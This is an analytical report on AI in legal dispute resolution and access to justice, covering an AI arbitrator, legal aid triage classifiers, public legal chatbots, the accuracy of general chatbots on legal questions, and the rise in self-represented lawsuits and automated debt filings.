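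People's views of AI also depend on what they think of human decision-making. Sargeant describes a study by Ludwig and colleagues (2024) that surveyed 298 members of the German public and 267 Bavarian judges. Members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after reading how much human judges' sentences vary. The judges, who already knew about the variation, did not change their minds.

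### When a fair process only feels fair

These surveys matter because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to obey the result. But trust is different from trustworthiness, as Flórez Rojas (2025) notes in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*. People can distrust a reliable court or approve of a careless one. Participants in the experiments by Chen and colleagues were as satisfied with a brief review as with a thorough one, so a court cannot judge from such approval whether its reviews are thorough enough.

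Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge the fairness of human and automated decisions on university admission, daycare places and moving refugees between cities. Some participants saw no reasons, some read only that the decision followed "applicable regulations", and some saw the general rule. Others also learned why the rule led to this result, or what would have led to a different one. Explanations about the particular case made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but helped the automated ones more, largely closing the gap in perceived fairness.

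That is encouraging for the kind of explanation the EU court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and participants could not check them, so a fluent but false explanation might have reassured them just as well. Language models are good at writing such explanations. An explanation protects someone only if it is true and leads to a correction when it reveals a mistake.

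### An arbitrator that checks what it heard

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that handles disputes outside court, has tried to build a hearing into software. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence from the documents, then gives the parties the summary to check and correct before it analyses the dispute and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the award.

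Letting parties correct the summary helps catch omissions, one of the hardest kinds of error for a reviewer to find. The asylum seeker whose summary left out a police visit could have pointed this out. The chance to make corrections may also make the process feel fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that offering a hearing before an AI judge, and making its decisions easier to interpret, narrowed the fairness gap. Much of that gap came from doubts about whether the machine was accurate and thorough, and a party who has read a good summary of their own case has some evidence on both.

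Being heard before the award is especially important in American arbitration because courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which do not normally include ordinary legal mistakes. Construction companies usually have lawyers who can check a summary line by line. A tenant without a lawyer might confirm that the system had understood everything she wrote and never learn that she had left out her best defence. Her consent to arbitration would also mean less if the clause were on page 30 of a standard lease.

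The design still leaves the human arbitrator to review a finished draft. The association could count how often parties correct the summaries and how often arbitrators change the drafts. If arbitrators almost never changed a draft, the parties' corrections might have made the drafts very good, or the arbitrators might have stopped reading them closely. To find out which, the association could give arbitrators a few deliberately faulty drafts and withdraw them before anyone signed them.

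## AI in legal aid offices and court self-help services

A tenant who has to correct an AI summary of her case or challenge a faulty decision would do better with a lawyer's help, but most people on low incomes cannot get it. Legal aid offices and courts now use AI to try to help more people. Some of these tools sort requests and draft answers well enough to be useful, but hardly anyone has measured whether the people who need help keep their homes or recover their wages.

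### How offices ration help

The Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States, estimates that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, for 92% of their civil legal problems, such as evictions and debts. Its *The Justice Gap Report* (2022) bases its estimates on a survey of about 5,000 adults, in which 46% of those who had not sought help for a problem gave cost as a reason. In the Australian state of Victoria, a survey cited in Justice Connect's *How sector-powered AI is helping people find the right legal help sooner* (2026) found that 78% of legal need went unmet. The surveys may define need differently, so the higher US figure does not show that Americans are worse off.

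Legal aid offices funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) helped 6.4 million people in 2024, but they turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help. To be eligible in 2026, a person living alone can usually earn no more than $19,950 a year.

A legal aid office first checks whether an applicant is eligible (intake), then works out what kind of problem the person has and how much help to give (triage). The Stanford Legal Design Lab describes hotline calls of five to ten minutes, mostly for screening and referral, and advice sessions of 45 minutes to two hours. Full representation, in which a lawyer takes on the whole case, takes the most time. A mistake in triage can therefore leave someone who needs a lawyer with only a referral.

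### Sorting requests for help

In *Semi-automatic Triage of Requests for Free Legal Assistance* (2021), Mistica, Lau and colleagues describe how they built the classifier that Justice Connect uses to route requests in Australia. Lawyers read 4,062 requests and labelled each with one or more of 33 categories. The best version of the classifier was trained on the 3,154 requests that at least three lawyers had read.

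Precision is the share of the model's labels that the lawyers agreed with, which was 78.1%. Recall is the share of the lawyers' labels that the model found, which was 58.8%. The F1 score combines them:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

This gives a score of 0.671 out of 1. The formula penalises a model that does well on only one of the two, for example by applying a label only when it is almost certain.

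| Group | Requests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,154 | 0.781 | 0.588 | 0.671 |
| People over 65 | 102 | 0.714 | 0.439 | 0.540 |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 54 | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.638 |
| Homeless or at risk of it | 175 | 0.801 | 0.591 | 0.681 |
| Household income under A$50,000 | 1,686 | 0.796 | 0.610 | 0.691 |
| Public housing tenants | 91 | 0.793 | 0.635 | 0.706 |

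The model scored slightly above average for public housing tenants and people on low incomes, so it did not serve every disadvantaged group worse. Its result for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people is uncertain because the data included so few of them. Its F1 score for them in criminal law was 0.571, compared with 0.650 for everyone, but the percentages imply that this was based on about seven requests, of which the model recognised four. If it had recognised one more, the score would have been above average.

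The evidence of a problem for older people is stronger, although their numbers were small too. They mostly asked about areas of law that the model usually handles well, but it did worse on their requests in most of those areas. Its F1 score for family law was 0.793 overall and 0.545 for older people. Only about 3% of the requests came from people over 65, so the model had few examples of how they describe their problems.

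The model also did poorly on rare problems. It recognised 501 of the 559 requests about employment and volunteering, but only two of the 34 about privacy and none of the seven about the environment. Developers who look only at the overall score have little reason to fix this, because recognising all 34 privacy requests would have raised the model's overall recall by less than one percentage point.

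A lack of examples only partly explains why the weakest categories did badly, though Sargeant suggests it was the main reason. The model scored 0.766 on building and construction with 61 examples, but 0.410 on public and administrative law with 165. A leaking roof is probably easier to recognise from a few words than a dispute with a government office, which could concern many different things.

The data include only people who found Justice Connect's website, answered its eligibility questions and described their problem in writing. Mistica and colleagues cite estimates that about 8.5 million Australians have a legal problem each year and only about 4.5 million get any help. A woman who doesn't know that her debt collector broke the law will not ask for a lawyer, so the model isn't trained on how she would describe the problem, and its error rate doesn't count the mistakes it would make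 on her case. Data on missed court dates have a similar gap because they exclude jailed defendants.

Justice Connect (2025) responded by collecting 12,000 more writing samples, including 2,000 from older people. It says the model's performance for older people has improved by 8% since it adopted the retrained version in December 2023, and that results for everyone else improved too. This suggests that better data helps, but even if the 8% means a gain of eight points, from 0.540 to 0.620, older people would still be below the original average.

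By July 2026, lawyers had labelled nearly 22,000 samples. Justice Connect says that early findings show fewer people abandoning the request form, and that staff spend less time on intake. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people get a lawyer, because if the number of volunteer lawyers stays the same, more completed forms could just lead to more refusals.

A single description may also leave out the most important fact. "My landlord wants me out" could come from a tenant with a court date next week or one whose landlord has only shouted at her. Newer systems based on language models can ask follow-up questions, as a good intake worker would. *That’s So FETCH* (2025) examines whether several small models together can sort requests as well as the most advanced models at a lower cost, which is important to charities that pay for each request.

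### Tools for the people who give advice

A survey found that legal aid organisations are adopting AI at twice the rate of other lawyers (LawNext, *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers*, 2025). In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for up to two months. Participants mostly used them for lower-risk work, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and translating legal language into plain English. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive and 75% intended to keep using the tools.

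These figures come from people's own impressions, with no comparison group that lacked the tools. Chien and Kim used a lottery to give some participants extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, and those participants did significantly better on a range of measures. The study is therefore better evidence that support helps people use AI than that AI helps legal aid offices serve more clients. It also found that women were much less likely than men to use or value the tools beforehand, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

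In Britain, four local branches of the advice charity Citizens Advice worked with the government to develop Caddy, which drafts answers for advisers. It uses Anthropic's Claude and looks up the charity's guidance and training materials. The developers ran a randomised trial that sent each adviser's question either to Caddy or, as before, to a supervisor. When Sargeant's review came out in July 2026, the only published account of the trial was a government blog post with a few headline results. The post gave no sample size or method, covered only advisers' experiences and said the trial "wasn't without issues". Six local offices already had Caddy, and the charity planned to expand it nationally that year.

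There is better evidence for a similar tool in the United States. Nava, which developed it, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered questions about public benefits, some with the help of AI-written responses. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot made their answers 40% more accurate on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. The questions were hypothetical, so no client received or lost a benefit because of an answer. In a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time.

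AI can also help court staff protect people who never ask for help. If a tenant does not respond to an eviction case, the landlord can win by default, but the court is supposed to check that the landlord's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that checks each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 6% more accurate on the average requirement. On requirements that involved searching many documents, the tool cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than court staff usually do. The tool might help busy staff more, or they might check its quotations less carefully.

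According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), about a third of eviction cases in Los Angeles County ended in default in 2023. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. Stanford researchers plan to test the default tool in the county, along with one that refers people to legal help.

### Three chatbots for the public

Academics built JusticeBot for disputes between landlords and tenants in Québec, so it can't help with other problems, such as a divorce or unpaid wages. It asks users a fixed series of questions and shows them similar past cases. It follows rules and does not generate new text, so it cannot invent a case. Sargeant describes an experiment in which ChatGPT made up case references and JusticeBot did not. People have used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times. In surveys, 63% of users said they understood their situation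 better and 66% said they understood their next steps, though users can also feel this way about wrong advice.

Beagle+, run by the People's Law School in British Columbia, covers a much wider range of problems. Its language model draws on a library of legal information that staff keep up to date. Before launch, it answered about 70% of 42 difficult questions correctly. After lawyers had reviewed 5,300 conversations and the developers had corrected its instructions and content, its reported accuracy was above 99%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first test used questions chosen to be difficult. An accuracy of 99% would still mean mistakes in about 50 of 5,300 conversations.

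Alaska's courts had less capacity for this kind of checking. Their virtual assistant, AVA, answers questions about probate, the process of settling a dead person's affairs. The team wanted complete accuracy and began with 91 test questions, but reviewing the answers took too much work, so they cut the list to 16. AVA is now available to the public, but the courts have not published its final accuracy.

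A shorter test can miss a much higher error rate. If a chatbot answered all 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, it could still plausibly get as many as one question in six wrong. With 91 correct answers out of 91, that upper limit would fall to about one in thirty. The team would also have to repeat the work whenever the law or the underlying model changed.

### Wider coverage, more mistakes

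A tool that covers more problems can help more people, but it can also give more people wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 tenants bring questions to a court's website. A rule-based questionnaire that covers 400 of them and is right 95% of the time gives 380 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and tells the other 600 tenants that it cannot help. A chatbot that answers everyone and is right 85% of the time gives 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones.

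The chatbot gives 470 more right answers and 130 more wrong ones, so it does more good overall unless a wrong answer does over 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about where to find a form would probably waste an hour of a tenant's time, while a wrong deadline could make her lose her home. The comparison assumes that the other 600 tenants would get no answer elsewhere.

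Courts can use more than one design. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes a portal that the non-profit Free Law Project is building for American courts. People can follow a series of buttons or ask an AI assistant, and both use the same content provided by the court. A court could use the buttons for deadlines and the AI to explain unfamiliar words.

The problem with narrow tools is that people give up on them. In 2020 the UK's Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot about arrangements for children after a separation. Over 12 days, 1,121 people visited, but only 26% started a conversation, and only 15% of those (about 44 people) continued after the first exchange. Users quickly noticed how little the chatbot covered. However, referrals to outside support reportedly tripled, so some people may have found what they needed and left.

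Accurate information can also be upsetting. In a study of EQUALS, a rule-based tool that explains disability rights to people with mental health problems, seven of the 22 participants learned from the tool that mental illness could count as a disability. But three participants became distressed while using it, and the researchers judged two unsuited to using it alone.

### Extra help or a replacement for lawyers?

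Critics worry that such tools will create "second-tier justice", leaving poor people with chatbots while rich people have lawyers. Supporters reply in the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Tools Can Close the Justice Gap* that most low-income people now get no help, so a chatbot should be compared with having no help. Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, makes a similar case for Boston, where legal aid offices turn away over 60% of requests.

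The supporters' reply is strong for people whom an office already turns away, but it doesn't address those who currently get a lawyer's help. Suppose an office's lawyers spend 20 hours on each of 100 full cases and one hour advising each of 400 other clients. If a chatbot took over all the advice, the lawyers could take on 20 more full cases, but 400 people would no longer speak to a lawyer. If a second office offered the same chatbot only to people it turns away, nobody would lose any help. Even with an unchanged budget, whether the chatbot replaces lawyers or adds help depends on how the office uses it.

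Satterthwaite fears the outcome critics consider worst, that a government will use cheap software as a reason to stop paying for lawyers. In April 2026 the White House proposed ending LSC's grants and leaving it $21 million to close down. LSC had received $540 million for 2026 and was asking for $2.14 billion so that its offices could serve the eligible people they turn away. LSC did not link the proposal to AI in its announcement, and governments cut legal aid long before chatbots existed. But if the cuts went ahead, the right comparison for many people who could previously have had a lawyer would be between AI and no help.

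*A Bridge or Substitute for Justice*, an article from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, discusses BarefootLaw, a non-profit that Gerald Abila runs from Kampala and that tries to bring legal help to remote parts of Uganda. If the nearest lawyer is a day's journey away, a remote service has nobody to replace, and it could act as a bridge by telling a farmer that her land dispute is worth the journey. It would become a substitute if she needed someone to speak for her in court and the service was all she could get. Supporters of automated legal help therefore have their strongest case in places like this, but these places also have the greatest need for a human who can take over, because a farmer with no other advice may be unable to tell when the answer is wrong.

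Chien and Kim see the greatest potential in tools that legal aid lawyers design and direct themselves, and suggest a voluntary "seal of approval" for good ones. The seal could protect people from the worst chatbots, but it would not stop a government from funding approved chatbots instead of lawyers.

### Do users get better results?

Sargeant found that none of the British studies or the 109 from other countries measured whether an AI tool changed its users' legal outcomes. The British trial of Housing Helper has no published results yet. In June 2025, Harvard researchers were running a randomised trial of AI advice for volunteer lawyers, according to Proof Over Precedent's *Should AI Dole Out Legal Advice to Lawyers?* (2025).

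The closest completed trial tested a self-help website without AI. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) reports a study by Bernal and Andy Yuan that randomly chose which tenants facing eviction in an Arizona court received self-help material. There was no evidence that the material improved attendance or results, and tenants who received it were more likely to owe their landlords more money.

The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes what appears to be the later version of this study. The material linked to a website where tenants could look up their case, learn about possible defences and fill in an answer to the landlord's claim. The material made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive an eviction order. They had previously done better than other tenants, perhaps because more of them paid the rent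 or settled. The researchers suggest that the website encouraged some of them to fight without giving them enough help to win, and that landlords responded more harshly as a result.

The coalition campaigns for tenants to have lawyers, so it has a reason to emphasise this result. Researchers who examine several groups may also find a difference in one by chance. Even so, the trial is a serious warning for anyone building an AI tool, because the suggested explanation does not require the website to have been wrong. A chatbot that made no legal errors could do the same harm if it told a tenant about a defence she could not prove.

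Greater participation in court cases is not necessarily a success. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that more people have represented themselves in US federal civil cases since generative AI became available, with no matching improvement in their results.

### A trial that follows the tenant

To find out whether AI tools help, researchers would have to assign them to clients at random and follow each client's case to the end. They could first test a chatbot as extra help for people a legal aid office has to turn away. Half would receive the usual list of other services, and half would receive the list and the chatbot. Researchers could also test the chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer among people who would normally get brief advice. Half would see a lawyer, and half would use the chatbot with a lawyer available if needed.

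Such a trial is practical. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (2020) set out to compare full representation, brief advice and written information for tenants in Albuquerque. In the Los Angeles trial of redesigned eviction notices and text reminders, Bernal and Caspi plan to measure how many tenants answer the claim, lose by default, find a lawyer or face an order to leave (*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, 2026). *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* also counts the days tenants stay in their homes. A chatbot trial should use the same measures and add what tenants owe at the end, since that is where the Arizona website seems to have done harm.

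The trial should count everyone it offers the chatbot to, including those who never open it, because people who use it may be more organised or less desperate than those who don't. Including non-users means the trial needs many more tenants. Detecting a fall in default judgments from 33% to 28% would take about 1,300 tenants in each group. If only a quarter of tenants used the chatbot and it reduced their defaults by the same five points, the fall across the whole group would be about 1.25 points, and detecting it would take about 22,000 tenants in each group.

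Researchers should also report results separately for older people and for tenants with limited English. They could reach the people missing from Justice Connect's data by recruiting from eviction filings instead of requests for help, because a court has the name and address of every tenant a landlord sues, including those who never ask for advice.

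## People without lawyers who rely on general chatbots

People with a legal problem can ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT instead of going to a legal aid office. According to Sargeant, about 8% of people in a representative UK survey in late 2024 had asked one for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax. In the United States, far more people now start lawsuits without a lawyer than before chatbots existed, but they still rarely win.

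### How often chatbots got the law wrong

In a 2024 study that Sargeant describes, Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing Chat and Google Bard questions from their free legal clinic. Of the first answers, 13% were correct under English law, 42% were too general to be useful, 25% got the law wrong and 21% used the law of the wrong country, usually the United States. Some answers left out time limits, and a person who misses a time limit could lose a good claim. The paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools.

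Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. They rewrote 100 requests for legal help from Reddit as short scenarios and asked each model which law would apply in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers then looked up the provisions the models cited and compared them with the models' summaries.

| | Any error | Major error |
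|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |
| Housing | 65% | 44% |
| Crime and traffic | 55% | 33% |
| Family | 51% | 34% |
| Employment | 44% | 32% |

The first column overstates how harmful the models were. One answer correctly gave a Californian landlord's deadline for returning a deposit as 21 days but cited the wrong subsection. That counts as a minor error, although it would not have hurt the tenant.

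The models may have done worse on laws that fewer people write about online. All 32 of their citations to the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained an error, compared with 39% of their citations to Australia's national employment law. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found a similar pattern in American case law, where models were most accurate on the Supreme Court's decisions and least accurate on those of the federal trial courts. This is bad for people without lawyers, because evictions and other everyday disputes often depend on local law. But the ranking of legal areas is uncertain, since Ryan and Hardie found that housing was one of the areas where chatbots did best in England.

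Curran and colleagues also asked every question ten times, and found that the models were much more likely to be right when they kept giving the same answer. A user could ask a question in a few separate chats and be suspicious if the answers differ.

### What newer models still miss

The 13% figure is too old to describe current models. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, for example, GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time. But that experiment gave the model all the facts it needed, and people who ask a chatbot for help often leave some out.

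In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues tested 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. They took 65 court cases about people who had illegally given legal advice without a licence and rewrote each client's situation as a request to a chatbot. Newer chatbots were more likely to advise on the particular case and less likely to suggest a lawyer. This partly reflects company policy. In its 2023 written principles, Anthropic told its models to suggest asking a lawyer, but in the 2026 version it compared the chatbot to "a brilliant friend" with a lawyer's knowledge.

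The audit measured how often chatbots gave advice, but not how often the advice was right. Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. They complained most that the chatbots did not ask for essential facts. Some of the immigration advice could have drawn the attention of officials who wanted to deport the person. The sample was small, and the attorneys did not compare the chatbots' advice with what these people would have done without any advice.

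Current models also struggle with longer legal tasks. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. These were complex assignments of the kind law firms handle, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots give tenants wrong answers.

A chatbot may also give men and women different advice. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four models how a Czech court should divide parenting time after a divorce. On average, GPT-5 nano gave a father who had repeatedly hurt the mother 2% of the parenting time, but gave a mother who had repeatedly hurt the father 22%. When the researchers called the parents "Parent1" and "Parent2" instead of Adam and Eve, the figures were 15% and 5%, so the names may have changed the result. But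 the answers varied a lot between runs, and the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

### What people ask and what they leave out

In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) studied real chatbot conversations, including 1,367 with legal content. In 71% of these, the user wanted practical guidance, most often about their rights and options. The median conversation had only two user messages, which leaves little opportunity for the questions a lawyer would ask.

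Many people tell a chatbot little or nothing about their situation. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) examined 3,847 questions that people sent to a Czech legal advice service's GPT-4 tool in 2023. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation, and some were just a word, such as "rent" or "divorce". That figure probably overstates the problem, because most of the questions were requests for general information, which may not require any facts, and the tool did not allow follow-up questions. GPT-4o classified the questions, and nobody checked the results. People who did give facts often gave too many, including private details that a lawyer would not have needed.

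The same chatbot can therefore help one person much more than another. Suppose a debt collector sues two women over credit card debts that are too old to enforce, in a state where making a payment restarts the time limit. The first types, "sued for credit card debt, what do I do?" The chatbot suggests offering a small monthly payment. She pays $20, which makes the whole debt enforceable again. The second names her state, says she last paid in 2017 and asks whether the debt is too old. The chatbot tells her to raise the time limit as a defence and not to pay anything yet. Each answer is a reasonable reply to its question, but only the second woman knew which fact mattered. A chatbot that asked for the date of the last payment would have helped both women equally.

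People also find it hard to tell when an answer is wrong. Sargeant describes a study in which Margaret Hagan asked 15 American adults to use Google Bard to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, even though some answers contained invented cases or referred them to organisations that could not help. They did not notice the errors and mostly ignored warnings about relying on the tool. Seven planned to use the answers as a starting point for more research, four wanted definitive answers, and two would have used the chatbot's text as evidence against the landlord. The participants were mostly well-off and comfortable with technology, so other groups might respond differently.

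*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. When participants did not know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. One question was about a neighbour who seemed ready to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer cited the general rule that demolition needs planning permission. The model cited a rule about conservation areas, and a reader without legal training would have little reason to notice that nothing in the question indicated the house was in one.

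### More lawsuits, similar results

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of cases involved a party without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in 2025. It rose most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the first complaint, and hardly changed in areas such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran a sample of complaints, including ones by lawyers, through an AI detector, which flagged almost none of those from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

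Chatbots are hard to prove as the cause of the increase in self-representation because everyone got access to them at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' cases as a comparison and found that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' cases, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says rising consumer debt could also have brought more people to court. I think chatbots are more likely to be the main cause, because the increase came almost entirely from people who were suing, not from people being sued.

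Plaintiffs without lawyers rarely won even before chatbots. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Shah and Levy studied cases that ended within 180 days and found that results barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Self-represented litigants still won less than 1% of these cases, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%.

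Because there are more cases, more people now get a settlement. Quick settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while quick dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Whether this is a net gain depends on what the settlements were worth and what the dismissed cases cost both sides.

Complaints that seem to be written with AI are dismissed somewhat more often than others. *The New Pro Se* identified them by their writing style, and found that judges dismissed 61.1% of their completed cases, compared with 53.6% for other complaints. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but that did not help them. The difference doesn't show that AI made good cases worse, because more of these plaintiffs were suing for the first time, and some may have had weak claims that they would not have filed without AI.

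Some litigants have also cited cases that do not exist. Sargeant reports that by April 2026, people without lawyers had apparently done this in at least 37 British cases after using a language model. This count doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because most litigants do not say whether they used AI and courts may miss some of them. American judges have sanctioned people for citing invented cases.

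Most US federal trial courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, according to Shah and Levy. They suggest courts could also send simple cases to lower-level judges or special procedures. That might shorten the queue, but people without lawyers mostly bring simple cases, so they would mostly get the lighter process.

An insurance company has sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it advised a claimant in a dispute with the company and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" who can practise law. If the insurer wins, companies may make their chatbots refuse legal questions again. That would protect people from bad advice, but it would also take away good advice from people who have no other source.

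### When the other side automates

Landlords, debt collectors and large companies can also use software to write and file court papers. Suppose a company has bought 10,000 old debts of $600 each. If it sues, 70% of people never respond, so it wins those cases automatically and eventually collects half of what they owe. It drops the case if a person responds. An average lawsuit therefore brings in $210. If each lawsuit costs $250, the company will not sue. If software cuts the cost to $150, it can sue all 10,000 people and make a profit of $600,000.

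Most of these people may owe the money, and a company is entitled to collect a valid debt. But if 5% have already paid or are the wrong person, the company sues 500 people by mistake and wins against 350 of them. Chatbots could stop this if they got enough people to respond, because the company would lose money on the lawsuits once fewer than half of people ignored them. But chatbots can't help people who never open the letter.

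There seems to be no published study of how much automation has increased debt lawsuits. Federal court figures are only indirect evidence, because state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including most debt and eviction cases. In federal courts, the number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year before chatbots to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

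Making legal documents easier to write can also hurt people who do respond. By mid-2025, the number of documents and other entries in the first 180 days of a federal case had risen by 38% in cases with a self-represented party and by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race. A tenant may have to read and answer 40 extra pages after work, while a company can pay someone to do it.

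The extra work also costs defendants money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025, according to a law firm that represents employers. A small employer that did nothing wrong may have to pay a lawyer to answer a long complaint that the plaintiff generated in ten minutes.

### Two tiers of legal help

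In 2022 the legal scholar Simshaw warned that AI could create a two-tier system of legal help. Harašta and colleagues describe a similar divide today, in which most people get general chatbots and a few get specialised models with better safeguards. AI has not made the most expensive lawyers cheaper either. Zhang and colleagues found that revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025, although their billed hours barely changed. They suggest that AI helps cheaper firms take over routine work, which leaves the top firms with clients willing to pay more.

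Supporters reply, as they do for legal aid tools, that the alternative is often no help. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, argues that people represent themselves out of necessity and that AI can be the difference between being heard and being dismissed outright. Colbert, who worked at a firm that represents defendants, also saw many filings that looked professional but were legally unsound. The available figures support part of the supporters' reply. The number of federal cases filed by lawyers has stayed about the same and household spending on legal services has not fallen, so chatbots do not seem to have replaced lawyers on a large scale.

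The case for chatbots is strongest when a person has no opponent, as when she applies for a benefit. A chatbot can then make her better off even if rich people have better tools. In a lawsuit, one side's gain is usually the other's loss. If a landlord and a tenant both use AI and the landlord's chance of winning rises from 70% to 75%, the tenant's chance falls from 30% to 25%, even if she writes a better defence than she could have before.

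Poorer people also seem to have benefited less from the increase in lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the average number of cases per quarter, these shares imply that lawsuits by people with fee waivers rose by about 31%, and those by other self-represented plaintiffs by about 72%.

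### What would show a net gain or loss

Better tests of chatbots would use messages people really send, including vague ones. Researchers could write a full set of facts for each test case but reveal a fact only if the chatbot asks for it. Lawyers could then judge whether following the advice would leave the person better or worse off than doing nothing. Comparing free and paid models, and clear and confused messages, would show who gets the worst advice.

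Court records alone would miss some of the benefits. They wouldn't show that a chatbot had helped a tenant persuade a landlord to return a deposit, or had correctly told someone to drop a hopeless claim. Researchers could follow a random sample of people with legal problems and ask whether they used a chatbot, how the problem ended and what it cost them.

For people who are sued, state courts would need to publish how many debt and eviction cases companies file, how many people respond, and how much each person ends up owing. The response rate alone could be misleading. Suppose companies file 10,000 debt cases a year and 70% of people do not respond, so 7,000 lose by default. If chatbots cut that share to 60% but cheaper filing raises the number of cases to 15,000, then 9,000 people lose by default. Researchers could check a random sample of the extra 2,000 judgments to find out how many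 of those people owed the money.
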